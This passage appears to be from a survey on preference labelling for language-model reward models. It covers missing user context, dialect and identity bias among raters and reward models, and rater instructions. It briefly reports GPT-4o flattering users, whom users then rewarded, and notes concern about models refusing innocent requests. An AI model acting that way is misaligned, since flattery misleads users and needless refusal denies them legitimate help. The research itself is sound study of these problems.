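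### How an assumed context changes the label

The effect on the labels follows from simple arithmetic. The share of raters who choose response A is a sum over all the contexts they might imagine:

share choosing A = sum over contexts of (how often raters imagine the context × how often A wins in it)

The numbers in this version of the coffee question are invented. Response A describes the benefits of coffee, and response B concentrates on the risks for people with high blood pressure. Raters prefer A 90% of the time when the user is healthy and 10% of the time when the user has high blood pressure. If they aren't told which and imagine a healthy user 90% of the time and one with high blood pressure the other 10%, they prefer A 82% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

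Now suppose that people with a health worry are more likely to ask, so that only 40% of the real users are healthy. If raters imagined users in the right proportions, A would get 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%. The raters' choices strongly favour A, although B suits more of the people who asked. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward minus B's is about 1.5 when it should be about −0.3.

Adding more raters will not correct this error, because it is bias rather than noise. A majority vote makes the error larger, because a majority of three such raters picks A about 91% of the time.

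With only two contexts, the error equals the amount by which raters overestimate the share of users in context 1, multiplied by the difference the context makes to A's chances: (0.9 − 0.4) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. Missing context therefore causes no error when the same response is better for everyone, or when raters happen to imagine users in the right proportions. A designer with a limited budget should look for prompts on which both factors are large.

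The labels alone aren't enough to identify these prompts. A would also win 82% of the time if half the raters imagined each context and A won 99% of the time in one and 65% in the other. A reward model trained on the labels averages over the contexts in the same way. Raters can also make assumptions about the speaker, such as guessing someone's race from their dialect.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposes to model preferences in two steps, first identifying the context and then judging the responses within it. It introduces datasets in which a change of context reverses the preferred response to the same prompt. Existing models generally did better with the extra context but sometimes gave it too little weight, so collecting context is useful only if the reward model learns to use it. Training on examples of these reversals helped a great deal.

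### How much do prompts leave out?

People leave a lot out of their prompts, and much of it isn't what they would consider obvious. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. Where a researcher had reworded a question after seeing an answer, Wen and colleagues compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained information that the first lacked. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. These cases show that users often discover what they should have said only when they see an answer. Because the study included only reworded questions, its figures can't be generalised to all prompts.

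Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents. The agents seldom asked for the missing information and instead filled the gaps from what they had learned in training. Their reports met the original need less well but were no worse supported by evidence. This is a concern for anyone who collects preference labels, because if the model and the rater both assume the same typical user, the response will look right to the rater, who will have no reason to notice the user who was left out.

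Even questions that seem to have one right answer can be incomplete. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to look for such questions in four common benchmarks, and it flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The question in their title comes from one of these benchmarks. The recorded answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which makes sense if "championship" means England's second division, the Championship. After a model rewrote incomplete questions, GPT-4o's score on one benchmark rose from 35% to 52%. This gain is a best case, because the rewriting model had seen the correct answers. The classifier that flagged the questions was right on only 77% of an expert-labelled set, so the flagged percentages are rough.

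### What happens when raters get the same context

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of what happens when raters receive the missing context. GPT-4o sorted 3,580 prompts from five chatbot evaluation datasets by what they left out, and a prompt could fall into several categories. About 76% were open-ended, 19% asked for an opinion, 18% lacked something essential, and 2% could mean more than one thing. The open-ended figure needs some caution, since a request to summarise recent research allows many good answers even if the user has left out nothing important.

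Three language models then decided which prompts needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 did. To supply it, the models wrote follow-up questions and possible answers. For the coffee prompt, a question might be "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer might be "Yes". Each prompt had about nine questions. GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent user. As a check, Malaviya and colleagues asked 251 people about the follow-up questions and answers for 154 prompts. Majorities judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic.

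Human raters then compared responses from three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the raters had the context. In the second, only the raters had it, and in the third, both did. Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair in every condition, for a total of 2,700 ratings. The table leaves out examples without a majority and gives the percentage on which most raters preferred each model. The rest were ties.

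| Models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |

When both the human raters and the models had the context, the winner changed in two of the three pairs. But the raters were then comparing different responses, and the models may have differed in how well they followed detailed instructions. When only the raters saw the context, the winner never changed, although Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9. AI judges were much more sensitive, and giving the context to them alone reversed the winner in all three pairs.

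Malaviya and colleagues report that when only the raters saw the context, agreement among human raters rose by about 3 to 5 points (from 71% to 75%, 66% to 71%, and 71% to 74%), but none of these changes was statistically significant. When the models also received the context, one of the three gains was significant, a rise of nearly 9 points for Claude and Llama. The gains for AI judges were mostly larger, up to 11 points, and all were significant.

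The human percentages also show less agreement than they seem to. They measure the share of judgements that match the majority for each example, so an example scores 67% when two of its three raters agree. Three raters choosing at random between the two responses would average 75%, or about 63% if they picked a tie as often as either response. All the human figures, with or without context, lie within this range or just above it.

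Malaviya and colleagues report much higher agreement among human raters, between 77% and 83%, on examples where one response met more of the user's stated requirements than the other. This makes sense, because such examples have a fairly clear answer. But the no-context figures they print for comparison are identical to those for the AI judges, so it is unclear how much human agreement rose when context was supplied.

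Context also changed the reasons that raters gave. GPT-4o sorted their written explanations by whether they concerned the surface of a response, such as its style, tone or length, or its content. Surface reasons became 5 to 7 points less common with context. This is encouraging, since a rater who knows nothing about the user has little to judge except how an answer reads. But the method may explain part of the drop, because meeting the user's stated needs counted as a content reason, and only raters who saw the context could give it.

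Malaviya and colleagues also examined which users a model's answers suit when prompts lack context. GPT-4o answered such prompts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how well each answer would suit different kinds of people. Gemini's ratings suggested that the answers best suited people in Western cultures, people on middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. When human raters repeated the exercise on 75 prompts, their ratings correlated fairly well with Gemini's on age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly on income (0.28), so the income finding rests mostly on Gemini's judgement.

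### Did context do the work?

Before choosing a response, raters who saw the context had to mark whether each one met each of the user's requirements. Raters without context did not do this. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing about the user from the effect of working through a checklist, which could make anyone more careful. The checklist might also push raters towards counting requirements, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that people who judge features one by one can reach a different verdict from people who judge the whole. A third group that saw the context without a checklist would have helped to separate these effects.

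The contexts were also synthetic. The same three models wrote the follow-up questions and selected the important ones, and GPT-4o chose the answers. The people who checked a sample judged whether a user could plausibly give such answers, but not how many users would.

Raters who share a context will agree more, even if the context is wrong. In the coffee example, 82% of raters choose A without any context, so two raters picked at random agree about 70% of the time (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18). If the designer tells every rater that the user is healthy, A's share rises to 90% and agreement rises to 82%, but the labels move further from what users need. If raters imagined users in the right proportions, A's share would be 42% and two raters would agree only about 51% of the time.

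The experiment is good evidence that context can change judgements, especially those of AI judges, but finding out whether context makes labels more accurate requires asking the users.

### Users' own ratings and other people's

Search engine researchers have long preferred to have the person who typed a query judge its results. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) calls such people "gold" assessors and its own student assessors, who had neither written the queries nor studied the topics, "bronze". It cites earlier work in which people judged the results of their own searches more usefully than outsiders did.

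In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot users' ratings of their own conversations with outsiders' ratings. Crowdworkers chatted with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, each contributing about ten messages, and then rated how much they had liked the conversation from 1 to 5. For 96 of the conversations, three other people read the transcript and rated it as if they had been the user. In conversations about an emotional experience, the correlation between the users' ratings and the average of the outsiders' ratings was 0.14, which is not distinguishable from zero. In conversations about a factual topic, it was 0.35. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of ratings put the conversations in the same order.

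Noise explains some of this. The outsiders agreed poorly with one another, with a chance-corrected score below 0.25. If that is the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of at most 0.5, and noise in the outsiders' ratings would keep the correlation below about 0.7 even if they were measuring the right thing. The observed correlations are well below that, but they are imprecise because there were only about 50 conversations of each type. The true correlation for factual topics could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to nearly 0.6.

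The outsiders could read the whole conversation but still missed something. In one example, a user talked about filing taxes and the assistant replied with remarks such as "cutting it close, huh?" The outsiders gave the assistant an average score of 4.3 for matching the user's style, but the user gave it a 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user had felt pushed to adapt to the assistant's casual tone, while the outsiders saw that the two ended up sounding alike.

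Outsiders can be fairly consistent when enough of them rate the same thing. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), 124 crowdworkers read conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and rated them from the viewpoint of the person seeking a recommendation. Real differences between conversations accounted for an estimated 30% of the variation in satisfaction ratings with a single rater, and 69% with the average of about five. For rapport, the figures were 15% and 47%.

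Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people who had wanted a film, so they could not check whether the outside raters were right. They also found that ratings of accuracy, trust, satisfaction and several other qualities largely rose and fell together, as if raters had formed one overall impression and used it to answer every question.

Telling outsiders more about the user helps less than one might expect. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave crowdworkers a profile of a real person who had answered an opinion survey, and asked them to guess which of two answers the person had chosen. The majority vote of three crowdworkers was right on 190 of 300 questions (63%), compared with 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 was right on 187. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the profiles, which often contained nothing relevant to the question. In their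 example, knowing that someone is a doctor gives little idea of what that person likes to drink.

AI judges are no substitute for users here. Numaya and colleagues report that an AI judge's scores for style matched outsiders' opinions more closely than users' own. *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for product reviews. A system interviewed customers, wrote their reviews and predicted their star ratings. Its predictions were closer to the ratings outsiders gave after reading the reviews than to the customers' own ratings. Outsiders and AI judges both see only the text, so a developer who validates an AI judge against outside raters may get good agreement without learning what both have missed.

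Judging health or financial advice without knowing about the user could be dangerous. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to rate the safety of advice from three leading models on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, the advice scored about 5, or "safe". When the judge was given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with debts, a chronic illness and little support, the same advice scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed the same or rose slightly. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts, and including a user's troubles in the prompt may itself make the judge more likely to flag danger. The advice is plausibly less safe for vulnerable users, but the two-point drop does not measure harm.

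### Comparing the remedies

Inventing a context is the cheapest remedy, and it works well for some purposes. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model can adapt its advice to a person with high blood pressure can say that the user has it. But in training data, a single invented context per prompt replaces the raters' assumptions with the developer's. It is better to write several contexts, collect labels in each, find out how common each context is among real users, and weight the results accordingly, though this multiplies the cost.

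Taking context from actual users avoids guessing what is typical, but users do not always supply what matters. Kempermann and colleagues asked people which personal details they would mention when seeking advice, and asked professionals which details mattered most for safety. They then added as many as five of these details to the prompts. Neither list fully closed the gap between scores given with and without a profile, even though the models could use the added details in their answers. A company could instead use what a user has said before. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) does this with real users in four Global South countries, building a profile of each person from earlier conversations and judging later health advice against it.

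Such profiles contain errors. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model extract facts about users from real conversations, and asked people to check them. When the checkers were unsure about a fact, it was usually because the model had generalised too far, for example by deciding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. Models also treated 20–40% more facts as relevant to a new prompt than people did. A rater who receives a profile full of irrelevant or mistaken details may judge responses by preferences the user doesn't have. In a small test, a second model flagged doubtful facts for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

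Developers can also ask users to rate the answers to their own prompts, so raters don't have to imagine the person asking. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people chose the response they would prefer to receive themselves, their milder preferences changed so often when they were asked again that the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". Users can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, and they may not know whether the medical advice they liked was correct.

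If only outside raters are available, a designer can ask them to write down what kind of user they have in mind, preferably before they see the responses. This would reveal the first factor in the formula. In the coffee example, 90 of 100 raters would write that the user is healthy, and 81 of them would choose A. The other ten would write that the user has high blood pressure, and one of them would choose A. The designer could then weight the two groups by their shares among real users, which gives the right answer: 0.4 × 81/90 + 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.42.

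The correction would be very imprecise because it depends on ten people in the second group, and the designer still needs to know the real proportions. It also works only if raters can report what they assumed. Fischer, Engelhardt and Sytsma warn that people have no special insight into their automatic inferences, and a rater who pictured a healthy adult without noticing may leave the box blank or make up an answer afterwards. A list of possible users might work better than an empty box, but it would also suggest users that raters had not imagined.

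The last remedy is for the model to ask a clarifying question. Ordinary preference labels tend to discourage this, because a rater comparing a question with a full answer sees that only the answer is helpful so far. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) delays the judgement. Each rater has an interpretation of the prompt in mind, answers the model's question accordingly, and sees the final response before choosing. The rater prefers the question if it led to the answer they wanted and the direct response did not. If both gave that answer, the rater prefers the direct response, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessarily. To produce enough training data, the project simulates these raters, one for each interpretation that human annotators have identified.

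In the coffee example, response A satisfies 42% of real users and response B the other 58%. A model that first asks about blood pressure and then gives the better of the two answers would satisfy 90%, and raters would no longer need to guess who was asking. But if the simulation has one user per meaning, a rare meaning counts as much as a common one unless the developer adds weights, and a meaning that no annotator thought of is left out.

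The prompts in Malaviya and colleagues' study had about nine follow-up questions each, which is more than people will answer before they get any help. A model has to choose the one or two whose answers would change its response the most. If a user asks about coffee, it is worth asking about their blood pressure but probably not about how long the answer should be.

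## Testing labels for bias about dialect and identity

Raters infer who is speaking from spelling, grammar and word choice, and this can change the label they give. African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary. Many Black Americans use it, though not all, and so do some people who aren't Black. In this variety of English, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) entered both sentences into Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company. The first scored 95% for toxicity and the second 6%. Perspective had learned from the labels of crowdworkers who saw the text but nothing about its author.

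### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap and colleagues first examined two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. Tweets with more signs of African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one collection and "abusive" in the other (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. These results don't prove that the raters misjudged the tweets, because the tweets in the two dialects may have differed in content and the error rates were measured against the raters' labels.

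The researchers therefore ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk that varied what workers were told about the same 1,351 tweets. Each condition used different workers and five labels per tweet. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, as estimated by a program, and a third saw the tweet with its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. All the workers said whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. The table gives the results for tweets in African American English. The mean scores count "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

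| What raters saw | Workers | Could offend anyone: "yes" | Mean | Offends me: "yes" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the scores for offending anyone. Only information about race significantly lowered the scores for the raters' own offence.

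So the same words got different labels when raters knew more about the speaker. But they also read in the instructions that some words, and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in African American English, and the race condition included worked examples that marked such tweets as not toxic. Raters may have understood the tweets better, or they may have followed a fairly strong hint. Sap and colleagues add that some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

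The experiment also doesn't show that the new labels were more accurate. Some tweets in African American English are insulting, and raters who excused all of them would lower the average too. A designer who copies this method should include some clearly abusive tweets in the dialect and check that raters still flag them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review from October 2026, still relies on the 2019 result. The closest recent work is *ModelCitizens* (2025), which compared raters who belong to the group a post targets with raters who don't. Outsiders rated posts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts targeting Asian people as less toxic. This supports the idea that a rater's relation to the people involved matters, but the study didn't test how raters' knowledge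 of the speaker affects their ratings.

### Raters' own attitudes

If prejudice explains the harsher labels, more prejudiced raters should give more of them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 American raters judge 15 posts and then fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and contained nothing vulgar or racist, and five contained swearing.

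Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). For the posts in African American English, racist beliefs did not significantly predict ratings of offensiveness, and their correlation with ratings of racism was 0.09. Racist beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation in how offensive raters found the anti-Black posts (the square of the correlation), and less than 1% of the variation in how racist they found the posts in African American English.

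In a second study, 173 raters judged 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters found the posts in African American English somewhat more offensive and more racist. The link between raters' racist beliefs and their offensiveness ratings was just short of statistical significance. Many of these posts also contained swearing or slurs. Conservative raters in the first study also rated swearing as more offensive even without any sign of the dialect, so part of the effect may have little to do with dialect.

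The paper's abstract says that raters with racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* repeats the claim. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence about anti-Black posts. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect, but only about 80 of the 641 raters were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

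Raters' attitudes also affect how they label other kinds of content. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, found that the political views and sexist attitudes of 109 crowdworkers affected how well they agreed with experts about misogynistic tweets. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, surveyed 4,309 people in 21 countries and found that personal moral values affected ratings of offensiveness far more than region did. A designer can therefore balance a pool of raters by race and country and still recruit people whose attitudes lean one way. The designer could detect this by asking raters a few questions about their attitudes, though raters may not answer honestly if they think their pay depends on the answers.

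### What reward models do with dialect

Most of this research concerns hate speech, where raters judge one text at a time. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models have a similar problem. It used 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. Software rewrote the prompts and responses in African American English, using grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. Mire and colleagues then ran both versions through 17 reward models.

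On average, the models scored the better response higher about 78% of the time in the original English and 74% in African American English. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by between 1 and 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored a response that supplied a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

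All 17 models also gave higher average scores to responses in mainstream English, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in African American English, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English regardless of the dialect the user writes in.

Mire and colleagues got different results with 2,365 texts written by people, mostly tweets, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts came without prompts and looked little like chatbot responses, so they are a poor test of a reward model. But the software's rewriting was also flawed. Speakers of the dialect gave the output of the spelling rules an average of only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one rewritten response has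 "uploat" for "upload". The models may therefore have given lower scores for strange text as well as for dialect. The accuracy figures also depend on the better response remaining the better one after the rewriting.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, August 2026) reported a less consistent pattern. Elle compared the scores ten reward models gave the same correct answers when reasoning problems were written in mainstream English and in African American English. Eight of the models had a statistically significant gap between the two versions. Across all ten, the mainstream version scored higher on algorithm problems (by 0.43), and the African American English version scored higher on logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). The 0.04 difference on mathematics was not significant. The sizes are hard to interpret because the models use different scales, but none of these effects exceeded a quarter of a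 standard deviation.

Mire and colleagues measured score gaps by changing the dialect of the response, whereas Elle changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. Training depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model that scores every response to a question in African American English half a point lower does not change what the policy learns. Elle's gaps could still do harm if a developer used the scores to decide which conversations to keep for training. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, because the dialect of a conversation can change which of two responses the reward model scores higher.

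### Do the gaps come from raters?

A reward model starts out as a pretrained language model, so it may have a bias before it learns from any rater. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle trained any reward models, so their tests can detect a gap but can't show where it came from. For one developer's reward models, Elle found a gap of +0.41 when the starting point was the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 when it was an instruction-tuned version, which suggests that the starting model matters.

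There is good reason to suspect that reward models' bias against African American English comes from pretraining. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models tested assigned a higher probability to a mainstream continuation than to one in African American English, even after a passage in African American English. Mire and colleagues also found that preference datasets contain very little of the dialect. Raters who never see it can't introduce a bias against it or correct one that a reward model already has.

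The best evidence that preference data can create a bias concerns stated identity. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of otherwise identical responses. Before preference training, the language models they tested differed in which versions they favoured. One preferred "white" to "hispanic", for example, and another did the reverse. After training on the same data from Reddit, the models all tended to favour "woman" over "man" and "black" over the other racial labels. One built on Llama 2 chose the "woman" version over the "man" version about 90% of the time. Models trained on Anthropic's 2022 data instead tended to favour "white" over "black".

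Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias came mainly from the data, because different models ended up with the same bias and different data led to a different one. This is convincing for their setting, but data includes more than raters' choices. The Reddit preferences came from upvotes, and readers may have upvoted comments that began with "I am a" because the next word was often "lawyer". A reward model could learn to score such openings highly even if nobody favoured women.

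Reward models can keep biases from pretraining even after preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, on identical preference data. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. This difference had narrowed but not disappeared after 77,000 comparisons. Roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, whichever preference data they learned from, but neither study tested dialect.

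To separate the two causes, a developer would need to vary both in one experiment. Two groups of raters would label the same conversations, one group with no special knowledge of the dialect and the other made up of people who understand it. The developer would then train a reward model from each of two pretrained models on each set of labels, and measure how far the dialect of a prompt changes the score difference between two responses. With invented numbers, the gaps might be:

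| | Ordinary raters' labels | Labels from raters who understand the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pretrained model 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Here, changing the labels reduces the gap by 0.30, compared with 0.10 for changing the pretrained model, so the raters matter more. The 0.10 that remains in the best case could come from something both pretrained models share or a mistake both groups of raters make. Each model would need several training runs, because chance can shift the results.

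Nobody seems to have done this for dialect. Pretraining probably explains much of the bias, because raters see so little of the dialect, but Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that enough preference data could strengthen, weaken or reverse the bias a model gets from pretraining.

### A matched-pair audit

A developer can test a set of labels for bias without knowing what causes it. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect, or only in a statement of identity, and see whether raters' choices change.

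Speakers of the dialect should write or check both versions of the prompt, and confirm that they mean the same and sound natural. It is better to vary the prompt and keep the same two responses, because users may have good reasons to prefer responses in one dialect, while it is much harder to justify choosing a different medical answer because of how the user writes. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

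Each rater should see only one version of a prompt, picked at random, among ordinary work. A rater who sees both will guess the purpose and try to be consistent. For each pair of prompts, the developer records the share of raters who choose a particular response, such as the more detailed one, and subtracts the share for the dialect version from the share for the mainstream version. The average of these differences is the gap, and its approximate 95% interval is

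gap ± 1.96 × s / √n

where n is the number of prompt pairs and s is the standard deviation of their differences. Suppose that an audit has 100 medical questions and 100 casual conversations, and that s is 40 percentage points within each group.

| Task | Detailed response chosen, mainstream prompt | Detailed response chosen, dialect prompt | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 70% | 58% | +12 | +4 to +20 |
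| Casual conversation | 50% | 62% | −12 | −20 to −4 |
| Both together | 60% | 60% | 0 | −6 to +6 |

Raters give people who write in the dialect less detail than other people about their health, perhaps because they assume that these users want something simpler, and more detail in casual chat. These gaps cancel out, so the overall average of zero doesn't show that the labels are fair. The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If 80% of real prompts were casual conversation, the average gap would be about −7 points, and would still not show the problem with medical questions.

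The developer should choose the tasks before looking at the results, since one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many prompts. The formula treats the pairs as independent, so the interval is too narrow if a few raters supplied most of the labels. In that case, the developer can recalculate the gap many times, each time with a random draw of the raters, and see how much it varies.

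The result is easier to interpret if the test includes a third version of each prompt, in mainstream English with ordinary typing errors. If this version produces the same gap as the dialect version, raters are probably reacting to untidy writing in general and not to the dialect. It also helps to run the same prompts and responses through the reward model. If the reward model's choices depend on dialect but the raters' don't, these raters are unlikely to be the source of the bias.

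### Choosing a remedy

Telling raters about the dialect takes little effort and can change their labels. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, information about race worked no better than information about dialect for the question about offending anyone, so it makes sense to explain what an expression means and leave out the writer's race. A note that "his ass" can simply mean "him" gives raters the meaning without asking them to imagine a Black person and guess what that person would say. Someone who knows the dialect should write the note, because a program that detects dialects will sometimes be wrong.

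Recruiting speakers of the dialect should help with meaning, but recruiting by race is a crude way to find them. In a large hate-speech dataset that *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed, white raters gave an average score of 0.07 and other raters 0.03, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.3. These averages might hide larger disagreements about particular words, but they give no reason to expect that changing a pool's racial mix would shift its labels much. A short comprehension test would find suitable raters more reliably. Speakers also disagree among themselves, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines how attitudes to reclaimed slurs (insults a group has adopted for its own use) vary within the communities concerned. Several suitable raters should therefore judge each disputed item. AI judges don't solve the problem, because all 19 models in *Large Language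 Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated texts in the dialect as less professional.

Hiding a user's identity from raters works best for names, photographs and statements such as "I am a man" that are irrelevant to the request. It doesn't work for dialect, because hiding the dialect means rewriting the message, and the raters would then judge something the user didn't write.

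If the data already exist, a developer can instead train the reward model to ignore identity. Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each comparison, added random statements of gender or race to the responses, and kept the original label. This greatly reduced the effect of the statements on the reward model's choices, with very little loss of accuracy. Training with statements about race also somewhat reduced the effect of statements about gender, and vice versa.

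This method assumes that identity never changes which response is better, but sometimes it does. Someone who asks about contraception, or how to treat a rash on dark skin, needs an answer that takes account of who they are. A reclaimed slur can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider, so a rater who can't see who is speaking has to guess which was meant. Raters need to see any detail that affects which response is best, and designers should check for this before hiding or randomising a detail.

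## Instructions, rater training and the wording of the question

Two raters who know everything relevant about a user can still disagree because they interpret "better" differently. One may pick the more accurate response and the other the more useful one. Instructions can prevent some of this disagreement if they define the criteria, specify which criterion takes priority when two conflict, and give raters a way to decide borderline cases.

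### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reproduces part of the instructions that OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters. According to the instructions, a helpful response does what the user intended, even if the user phrased the request badly, and doesn't ramble. A truthful response is accurate and doesn't mislead. For instance, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the premise, not say that the reason is unclear. A harmless response doesn't hurt people, damage property or the environment, or give bad real-world advice.

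For most tasks, raters were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. But a response ranked higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a "high stakes" subject such as medicine, law or loan applications. If two responses were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters had to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell which one that was. In borderline cases, they were told to choose the response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

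Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A gives five clear steps but wrongly adds that red wine gets its colour from the grape's seeds rather than its skins. Response B contains no errors but says only to wash the shirt soon. A wins because it is much more helpful, its mistake is small, and laundry is not a high-stakes subject. If A had recommended a cleaner that ruins cotton, B would win, because OpenAI's definition of harm includes damage to property. Now suppose the user had asked about a child's dose of painkillers. B would also win if A had given a full schedule with one slightly wrong figure and B had only said to follow the label.

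These rules applied to OpenAI's final evaluations, but when raters labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could therefore have preferred the painkiller schedule in training and rejected it in evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that teaching a model when to refuse raised design problems they had not solved, including the risk that it would refuse innocent requests. Anyone who reuses preference data needs the instructions the raters were given, because raters with opposite priorities can produce the same label.

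Earlier in the project, raters also marked whether each response was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody might use the text. It replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group or contained violent content.

In an anonymous survey, all 19 OpenAI raters who replied said the instructions made their task clear, yet pairs of raters agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without its screening test, agreed 77% of the time, so screening probably did not cause the agreement. The instructions may have helped, but OpenAI had no comparison group without them.

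### Harm without a definition

Anthropic let its raters decide intuitively what counted as "harmful". Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that raters had interpreted the word very differently. When trying to provoke harmful behaviour, some asked about violent crime or bestiality, while others asked about farts or what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how serious each attempt was, so in training a silly question counts as much as a dangerous one.

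The auditors also read about 4,200 of the responses that raters had judged less harmful than the alternative. By their count, only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the other response.

The raters correctly answered the question they were given. They had to choose a response even when both were harmful, and nonsense is less harmful than instructions for a crime. A "neither is acceptable" button would have shown which labels meant "good" and which meant only "less bad". A definition of harm would not have improved the model's responses.

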